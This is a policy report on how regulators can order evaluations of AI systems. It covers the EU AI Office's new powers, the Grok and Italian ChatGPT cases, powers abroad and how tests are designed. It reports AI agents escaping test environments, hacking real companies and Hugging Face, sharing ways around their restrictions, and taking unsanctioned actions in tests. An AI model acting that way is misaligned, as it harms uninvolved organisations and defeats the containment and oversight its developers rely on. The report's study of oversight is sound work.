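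Talking to the provider is often quicker than ordering an evaluation. A provider that hears about the 40 complaints may fix the chatbot within days, while an evaluation requires consultation, reasons and time to set up access. The provider may also speak more freely if it doesn't expect a fine. But outsiders can't see what the provider promised or whether the AI Office checked the fix. Christoph warns that if the first structured dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation.

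The preference for dialogue may also reflect a shortage of staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when the powers took effect. Christoph considers the AI Office significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus has since added chatbots and platform systems to the AI Office's work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission still faced criticism in October 2026 over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

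Outside experts can do some of the testing, but officials still have to choose the cases, write decisions that will withstand a court challenge and judge the results. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", which leaves the amount to the annual budget negotiations. With so few people, the AI Office will probably have to turn down some evaluations that the Act would allow.

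## What regulators did in the first AI cases

The AI Office gained the power to evaluate models in August 2026, and by early December there was no public sign that it had used that power. It had so far responded to its most serious case, in which AI models broke into other organisations' computers during tests, by asking questions. European authorities had already acted in two chatbot cases under other laws. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, and in January 2026 the Commission began investigating the social network X over sexualised images from its chatbot Grok.

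### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

According to AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where AI developers store and share code. OpenAI had not released the models. On 30 July Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

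Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official as saying that both companies had told the Commission about the hacks before going public. The official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". Its enforcement powers were due to take effect a few days later.

The first formal requests, on 24 August, went beyond the two incidents. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much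 access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the questions also covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission separately asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules.

Virkkunen didn't name the companies that received the security questions. She said some providers had not received any because the Commission was already in close contact with them, so OpenAI and Anthropic may not have been among the first recipients. According to Euractiv, if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and fine the company if it doesn't answer that.

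On 4 September, researchers reported a further incident, in which thousands of OpenAI's agents had left about 18,000 messages on a German-language site for programmers, sharing answers to test questions and ways around their restrictions. Three days later, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission had received an incident report and was "looking into it".

By 9 October, ten weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the Commission had sent both companies requests about the incidents themselves, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The AI Office sent them after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

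Incomplete replies to these formal requests could entitle the AI Office to order an Article 92 evaluation, but it isn't clear that gaps in voluntary documents would.

The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss these incidents and how far people can still monitor advanced models. Euronews reported that the panel's experts told Virkkunen that leading developers had inadequate security and safety practices and that many incidents might be going unreported. The panel then contributed questions to the requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November. The Commission's account does not mention a qualified alert.

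The companies had to describe every containment breach by a model, state whether it had affected the EU, and explain how they had since changed their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur. Asking about every breach could reveal incidents that nobody outside the companies knew of, but the Commission has no simple way to check that the answers are complete.

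On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So as of 6 December, the AI Office had not ordered an Article 92 evaluation in this case.

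The implementing regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, treats evaluations as a separate procedure from proceedings that may end in a fine, so opening an investigation would not amount to ordering an evaluation.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Talks about access to Anthropic's model had begun in the spring. If ENISA can share its results, the AI Office may need to order less testing of its own. But a company that grants access voluntarily can presumably also limit it, and ENISA's tests may not check whether a model stays inside its test environment.

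Campaigners want the AI Office to go further. Uuk describes an open letter in which three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They argue that the EU needs to be able to verify what providers declare about themselves, because the Act's strictest duties depend on those declarations. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, another campaign group, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

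### Does the Act apply to a model that is still being tested?

The AI Office has a legal reason to be careful. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models not yet on the market or in service. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to such work. He thinks it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped from a test.

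The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. Neither company planned a real-world test, but the models acted on real systems. Uuk, who works on European policy at the Future of Life Institute, told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment.

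A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, and Euronews noted that the incident had affected customers in the EU. The Commission also told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately.

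Recital 97 of the Act gives this argument some support. Under the recital, a model used for purely internal processes does not count as being on the market if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and the rights of people in the EU are not affected. An attack on a site with European customers might well affect their rights. But a recital only helps courts interpret a law and can't impose a duty by itself. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging incidents case by case was "not enough for legal certainty".

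The Commission's other main argument rests on Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. Most development happens before release, so the word "development" would have little effect if the article covered only what happens afterward. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research.

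A company could reply that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, and that its provider must then look back at the risks from development. On that reading, an escape by an unreleased model would not breach Article 55 when it happened. The company could add that the incidents happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines for breaching these duties, although the duties had already applied for a year by then.

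These objections would be weaker against an evaluation than against a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in the EU, and the research exemption doesn't cover those models. The AI Office could test how those models behave when a test environment has a weakness, without first deciding whether the Act applied in July. The subject would also clearly fall within its powers, because the European Commission lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that these providers must address.

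The models on sale may behave differently from the ones that escaped. The AI Office could evaluate the escaped models more safely if the companies have since released them. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission would not say in September which model versions were available in the EU.

The spokesman who had confirmed the incident report said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Scannell told MLex that the AI Office has no power to restrict a model. Article 93 does give the Commission that power, but a recall would do little about a model that was never on sale.

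### Grok's sexualised images

Grok created and published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women on X in nine days, according to figures from the *New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate cited in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Some images on the platform may have been child sexual abuse material. Because Grok posted the images publicly, regulators could see the harm without testing anything. The European Commission had already sent X a request for information about Grok in September 2025, which covered antisemitic posts, according to the news site IT-Online.

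On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, had opened its own investigation earlier that month.

The Commission used platform law because the AI Office's powers and the AI Act's ban on such image generators both took effect later in the year, according to Help Net Security. The Digital Services Act already applied to X. Its Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The Commission could therefore treat Grok as a feature of X without having to decide what kind of AI model powered it.

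This choice is also why the Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's functions to the platform in the EU. A company can breach its duty to do this even if its product turns out to be harmless, and the main evidence is the company's own risk assessment. The law is less useful against the same model in a product that isn't part of a very large platform.

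X changed Grok while regulators were still preparing their cases. It first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then announced further restrictions under pressure from European regulators. An official told reporters that the Commission was not convinced by these measures, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. The Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026) reports that the Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised".

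The European Commission did not order a technical test of Grok when it opened the case. Its next steps were to request evidence, hold interviews and carry out inspections, and it could also accept remedies from X, according to PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*. The Digital Services Act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. An earlier case against X began in December 2023 and took two years to reach its first decision, a €120 million fine for deceptive design and a lack of transparency, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*.

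Since the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office could also test Grok on X itself, and it can now enforce the AI Act's new ban. The ban doesn't apply to what Grok did in January, so the Commission still needs the Digital Services Act to address that.

### Italy's restriction of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation on its own initiative after reading about the bug in the press, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). OpenAI publicly confirmed the incident.

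On 30 March, ten days after the bug, the Garante used its GDPR powers to impose an immediate temporary limit on OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data (Chiara, 2025). It did not conduct a technical test first. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. As well as raising concerns about the bug, the Garante questioned whether OpenAI had a lawful basis for using personal data to train its models and whether it did enough to keep children off the service.

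The Garante lifted the limit on condition that OpenAI took steps that included publishing a privacy policy explaining how it used people's data. Within weeks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, OpenAI had published the policy, let people opt out of the use of their data for training, and introduced age checks. ChatGPT was available again in Italy by the end of April.

The Garante took much longer to impose a fine. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public awareness campaign. A court in Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026, PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports. The court decided the case on jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The GDPR normally puts the authority in the country of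 a company's main European office in charge of cross-border cases, and OpenAI had set up its European headquarters in Ireland during the Italian investigation.

### Where an early evaluation would have helped

An early evaluation would have been most useful in the Grok case. In January X said it had restricted the tool, and the Commission doubted the restrictions were good enough. X's documents could describe a new filter, but officials could find out how often it failed only by sending Grok requests and counting the results. They would have had to test lawfully, for example by using photographs of consenting adults, and repeat the test each time X changed the tool. The Commission would still need X's risk assessment, because the test would not have shown whether X had assessed the risks before launching the feature.

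A test would have added little in Italy. Officials could have checked the age controls in an afternoon by trying to register as a child, but the other main questions were what OpenAI told its users and whether it had a legal basis for using their data. The restriction produced changes faster than an evaluation probably would have. Test results would not have stopped the court from overturning the fine, because it didn't consider the substance of the case.

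The OpenAI and Anthropic case involves both kinds of question. The companies' logs are the best evidence of what happened in the summer. A new test can't reconstruct those events exactly, because a model may act differently each time. But the Commission has also asked what the companies have changed since, and a written answer can't establish that the new safeguards work. Somebody has to run the models again under controlled conditions to see whether they stay contained.

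The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers, has shown that testers can measure this kind of behaviour. It put agents through a fictional cybersecurity exercise 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, about 8% of the total runs, according to a Reuters report on Euronext. Anthropic's agent took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's took two. Some of the agents had engaged in sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. If the AI Office orders a similar test, it will have to make its test environment more secure than the ones the models escaped from.

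## Powers to order evaluations outside the European Union

Regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea can make an AI company answer questions about a product on sale, but few can make it submit that product to a test. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, has the clearest power to do so. It can require a company to run a specified test while officials watch, but only for the kinds of online service it regulates. Government institutes in Washington and London do much of the testing of advanced models, but they need the developer's consent unless the model is free to download.

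| Authority | Can it compel a test of a deployed general-purpose system? | Trigger | Who would test | Best-known AI case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission | Not expressly; it can demand documents and written answers | A possible unfair or deceptive practice, or an industry study | Its own staff, as ordinary users | Demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | A company's agreement, or a model anyone can download | Its own staff | Tests of DeepSeek's models, 2025 |
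| California and New York, under their frontier AI laws | No; developers must disclose and report | Release of a model, or an incident | The developer | Published safety frameworks |
| Ofcom | Yes, for regulated services | A need for information to do its job | The provider, with Ofcom watching | Investigation of X over Grok, 2026 |
| UK data protection regulator | Partly; it can examine how a system handles personal data | None | Its own staff | Snap's My AI chatbot, 2023–24 |
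| South Korea's science ministry | Not expressly; it can demand material and inspect premises | A suspected breach, or a complaint about one | Ministry officials | Grace period since January 2026 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, as part of an inspection | None stated | Officials, with the provider's help | Tests of chatbots before release |

### The Federal Trade Commission

The woman in Utah sent her complaint to the FTC, whose main power over chatbots comes from a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if its benefits don't outweigh that injury. Offering a chatbot that tells people to stop taking lithium could meet that definition. If the company had advertised the chatbot as medically reliable, the FTC could also allege deception.

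The FTC has two main ways to demand evidence. It can send a civil investigative demand when it has "reason to believe" that somebody may hold information relevant to a possible violation. It doesn't first have to show that the company probably broke the law, but it must describe the conduct it is investigating, and it needs a court order to force a company to comply. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can also order companies to file special reports, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing.

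The courts have set a low threshold for such demands. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or "just because it wants assurance" that a company is obeying the law. The demand must still be reasonably relevant and not too vague.

Neither power expressly lets the FTC make a company run a new experiment. The FTC might argue that a "special report" can include new results, but the company would probably reply that it has to report only information it already has or can compile. In September 2025 the agency used section 6(b) to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, how they test and monitor companion chatbots for effects on children. It also sought documents in the demands it sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026.

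The FTC can obtain a testing requirement at the end of a case. In 2023 it alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement banned the company from using the technology for security for five years and required it to test any similar system it used later. For a chatbot, the agency would have to build its case before it could obtain a test.

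### Testing by agreement in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, is the federal body best equipped to test advanced models, but it can't demand access to them. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. An agreement can give testers access faster than a contested order, but a company can refuse to sign one, and a company under suspicion has more reason than most to refuse.

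CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model if the developer publishes its weights. In September 2025 it reported tests of several downloadable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on the US models it tested to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. An authority therefore mainly needs compulsory access for closed models, which only their developers can run. It would still need a chatbot operator's cooperation to see the chatbot's hidden instructions and filters, even if the underlying model is open.

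### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

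California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But SB 53 does not let any official order an evaluation in response to a worrying report. The attorney general could sue a developer for making a false statement about catastrophic risk and seek test results as evidence, but this would be a slow way to find out whether a model is safe.

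New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. The legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers regularly engage independent evaluators and describes this as going further than either state's law.

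The complaints about medication would probably fall outside both laws. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Harm to the same number of people one at a time, through a chatbot's bad medical advice, would not meet this definition.

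State attorneys general can also use consumer protection law. In December 2025 dozens of them wrote to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies about chatbots that encouraged users' delusions, and asked the companies to let third parties audit their models for such behaviour. The request was not binding, but the attorneys general warned that the companies might already be breaking state laws.

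### The United Kingdom

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can send a company an information notice when it needs information to carry out its online safety duties or decide whether to use its powers. It doesn't have to suspect a breach, but it must act proportionately. The notice can require the company to let officials watch remotely as it performs "a test or demonstration" of a specified kind. Ofcom could therefore tell a provider which messages to send to a chatbot and see the answers as they appear. Ofcom can also commission a report by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The maximum fine for ignoring a notice is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

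The Act may not cover the chatbot. It applies to services on which users share content with each other, to search services and to pornography. Ofcom explained in 2024 that a chatbot counts as a search service if it searches several websites, and that a platform on which users share their own chatbots is also covered. A chatbot that only talks to one user at a time and doesn't search the web may fall outside the Act. In the Grok case, Ofcom could therefore investigate the images on X more easily than the separate Grok app. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. Bad advice about lithium isn't usually illegal content, so that change alone might not bring the complaints within Ofcom's powers.

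The UK data protection regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office, can issue an assessment notice without suspecting a breach of the law. The company must then let officials examine whether it complies with data protection law, which can include inspecting equipment and watching how it processes personal data. This power would suit a complaint that a chatbot reveals users' medical histories, but not a complaint that it gives dangerous advice.

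The regulator's best-known chatbot case concerned Snap's written assessment of the privacy risks of My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, which was built on OpenAI's technology. In October 2023 the regulator issued a preliminary notice against Snap, provisionally finding that it had not properly assessed those risks, particularly to children. Snap revised its assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024.

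The UK's AI Security Institute has much more experience of testing models but no statutory power to demand them, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The institute examines what models can do, how well their safeguards hold, and how much the models help people do dangerous things they couldn't already do. It can publish its findings but can't make a developer act on them.

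Ofcom and the Institute might compensate for each other's weaknesses if the Institute designed a test and Ofcom required a provider to run it. This would work only if the service were regulated and the question related to Ofcom's duties.

The UK government promised in July 2024 to introduce legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models. Schwab and colleagues identified draft laws in Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya that would impose binding evaluation duties, but none in the UK by 30 July 2026. A bill from Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, would have required businesses that develop or use AI to let accredited third parties audit their systems, but the government did not adopt it. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since called for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

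### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 40, if the Ministry of Science and ICT suspects that an AI company has breached certain duties, or receives a complaint about such a breach, it can demand material from the company or send officials to its premises. A complaint can therefore be enough to start an investigation, without the "reasonable grounds" that the EU's AI Office needs. If officials confirm a breach, the ministry can order the company to stop or correct it.

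Investigators search for documents and other evidence, and Article 40 doesn't expressly provide for technical tests. It also covers only some duties, mainly labelling AI output, managing the risks of the systems trained with the most computing power, and protecting people from "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and hiring. A user whose chatbot gave bad medical advice would have to show that one of these duties applied, and users of general chatbots in the EU have the same problem.

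The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is negligible for a large developer. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year for fines, during which it planned to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of human rights. This gives companies time to learn the new rules, but officials also get less practice at investigating before they can impose fines.

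In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator examined DeepSeek's newly launched chatbot app and found that the app was sending data to a company linked to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The regulator didn't need special access to the model because officials could observe the data leaving the app. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in the country and resumed them in April after changing its privacy practices.

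### China

Chinese authorities have had binding power to inspect public generative AI services since August 2023. Article 19 of China's interim measures requires providers to cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give the authorities any necessary technical support. The article does not require the authorities to suspect a violation before they inspect. The power applies to services already in use, although the Cyberspace Administration's best-known tests took place before companies released their chatbots.

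A Chinese technical standard published in 2024 requires evaluators to ask a model at least 1,000 sampled questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The standard covers discrimination and unreliable answers, but also content that the state considers politically harmful. A numerical pass mark makes the result easy to use, but a model can pass and still give dangerous answers to distressed users.

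### How often laws require somebody to test a model

The mapping by Schwab and colleagues suggests that the gap between testing and legal power is widespread. The mapping covers the EU and 19 countries with no frontier developer of their own, including the UK, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and Kenya, so it excludes the United States and China.

Five researchers searched laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They included documents that defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, or responded to risks specific to it. They recorded each relevant section separately, using the original text, and classified who had to act, what they had to examine and when. If a full search found nothing in an area, they recorded a "confirmed absence". Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

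The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluation or verification in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions. Only six were in binding law, and only two of those, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, applied to the company that built the model. The paper's abstract nevertheless concludes that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, which is inconsistent with counting the Korean article. That article asks companies to "endeavour" to have high-impact AI certified, so the abstract's reading seems closer to the practical effect.

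Companies usually do the testing themselves. Ninety of the provisions provide for self-assessment, 30 allow an independent third party to do the testing, and 30 assign it to a national authority. These groups overlap because some provisions offer a choice. Another 23 set up institutes, test programmes or similar arrangements without requiring anyone to undergo a test. The provisions seldom define a failing result.

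Some of the provisions apply after a product is in use. Japan's guideline on buying generative AI for government requires suppliers to have their systems checked again after a major model update. In its guidance, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects an annual outside review of the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers. Neither provision gives an authority a way to respond to a series of complaints.

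The researchers also recorded when companies and authorities must assess large-scale risks, counting these assessments separately from evaluations. Five provisions applied only after release, six only before it and 13 at both stages, while 31 covered a system's whole life. A duty that covers a system's whole life does not necessarily let anyone order a new assessment when new evidence appears.

Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Their mapping may understate regulators' powers because it leaves out most laws that apply to all technologies. It would not count a general power to inspect any company's equipment, for example, even if a regulator could use that power on a chatbot. The mapping also covers only what the texts require, so it can't show whether anybody runs the tests or whether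 companies treat "voluntary" guidance as an order. One Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey".

### Proposals for a US testing law

American developers have promised outside scrutiny, but Congress has not required it. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

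Two drafts in Congress would go further. A House draft from June, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require audits of leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on the final wording, it could suspend the California and New York disclosure rules.

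The Senate draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of unsafe models. A company could challenge that decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Because the power to block a release applies before deployment, it would not cover a chatbot that becomes dangerous after an update, unless the law treated the update as a new release.

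In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, limits on using AI to speed up its own development, and a slower overall pace for the most advanced AI.

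Under the third principle, outside evaluators would work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei also wants independent audits, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, and government authority to block training or releases. He argues that only a legal requirement can ensure that every company complies.

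Embedded evaluators could make an order on suspicion quicker to carry out. After a complaint, someone who already knew the company's systems could look for the relevant tests and logs within days. Embedded evaluators might also notice a problem before any user complained. But evaluators who rely on a developer for daily access may become reluctant to criticise it, and those looking for catastrophic risks may pay little attention to the medical advice a system gives. A law would have to specify whether embedded evaluators could report directly to a regulator and whether a regulator could tell them what to examine.

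David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would benefit from rules their smaller competitors couldn't afford. Sacks argued that a big developer with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and embedded evaluators, but that this approach would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that developers are responsible for safety and that public fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

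Sacks's objection is somewhat persuasive against requirements that apply to every developer at all times. A law could exempt small companies, as California does for most of its duties, but VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, which users can download and strip of their safeguards. The objection is weaker against evaluations ordered on suspicion, because a company that gives no grounds for concern would not be tested. Such evaluations could still favour large companies if they used complaints to have regulators investigate their rivals, or if small companies couldn't afford to respond to an order.

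*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system. Liability gives a company a reason to test its own product, because it may have to pay people it injures. But a claimant can sue only after being injured, and must then show that the product was defective and caused the injury. This is difficult to prove when the product is a chatbot, the conversation was private, and the developer has since changed the chatbot. Legislators can also use both approaches. The EU's new strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026, four months after the AI Office gained its evaluation powers.

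VandeHei and Allen report that, as of 2 December, no new law had followed the developers' appeals that began in September. A US regulator with 40 complaints about a chatbot could still demand the company's records and test the public version, but it would usually need the company's consent to access the model itself.

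## What access an evaluation needs and what its results can show

A regulator with grounds to order a test must still decide what to test for. Suppose it has received complaints that a chatbot encourages self-harm. Before testers can check that claim, someone must decide what counts as encouragement, whose conversations to imitate and how many failures are too many. These decisions also determine what access the testers need. An ordinary account is enough for some questions, while others require the provider's logs, its model weights or interviews with its engineers.

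### From a suspicion to a testable question

According to Wang and colleagues, when a system has only one task, testers know what it should do, they can limit the test to the inputs it will receive, and other testers can repeat their work. Testing a general-purpose system has none of these advantages. A specific complaint restores some of them by giving testers one behaviour to look for and one kind of conversation to examine.

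The authority could define a failure as a reply that approves of self-harm, helps the user to carry it out or discourages the user from seeking help. Two clinicians would grade each reply without knowing which chatbot produced it, and a third would settle disagreements. The clinicians would separately count lesser faults, such as a cold tone or a missing helpline number, because a combined failure rate of 5% could mean 50 dangerous replies in 1,000 or 50 curt ones.

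The test population is the set of conversations the authority wants to draw a conclusion about, here those in which a user shows signs of being at risk. Testers and clinicians would write conversations that vary in length, language, the user's age and how openly the user describes the problem. Repeating only the conversations from the complaints could confirm that the failure exists but could not show how common it is.

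*How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, recommends that testers reach a system the way its users do, in realistic conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute advises choosing settings that suit the purpose of the test, which may be to measure a model's best performance or its performance in normal use. The self-harm complaints call for normal settings. A test of whether a model could help with a cyberattack calls for its best performance, since a determined attacker would try to get that.

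Testers would also run the same conversations on a competitor's chatbot for comparison. If the provider's previous version is still available, they would run them on that too, to find out whether an update caused the failure.

The authority must decide in advance what result would lead it to act. The AI Act sets no acceptable failure rate, so this is a judgement about how much harm each failure could do. If the authority sets the limit at 1% and plans 1,000 different conversations, ten failures would be exactly on the limit, but chance could easily move the count a few either way. The authority could therefore adopt this rule:

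- 18 or more failures: the rate is above the limit
- 3 or fewer failures: the rate is below the limit
- 4 to 17 failures: the result is inconclusive

If the true failure rate were 1%, about 1.4% of such tests would produce 18 or more failures, and about 1% would produce three or fewer.

More conversations make an inconclusive result less likely. If the chatbot really failed 2% of the time, a test of 1,000 conversations would have about a 70% chance of reaching 18 failures. With 3,000 conversations, the authority would need 42 failures, but the chance of reaching that number would be about 99%. An authority that considers 1% too lenient for such a serious failure could choose 0.1%, but it would then need 10,000 conversations to apply the original rule.

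These figures assume that the conversations are independent. Testers who run ten scripts 100 times each will learn a lot about how the system responds to those scripts, but much less about how it responds to users in general.

Testers should write down the definition, the conversations and the limit before they start. An official who chooses the limit after seeing 12 failures can decide whether the system passes, and the provider's lawyers will point this out. The UK AISI also recommends reporting results in enough detail for others to replicate them, and checking the transcripts. Otherwise, if a test account expired halfway through, a grader might count several hundred error messages as safe replies.

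### Which access answers which question

Wider access can help evaluators explain failures as well as count them, but it exposes more of the provider's secrets and takes longer to arrange. The table matches each kind of access to a question about the self-harm complaints.

| Access | Question it can answer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How often does the chatbot fail in conversations like these? | Usage limits, and no view of the cause |
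| Interface without filters | Does the model produce dangerous replies that the filters usually stop? | Doesn't show what users see |
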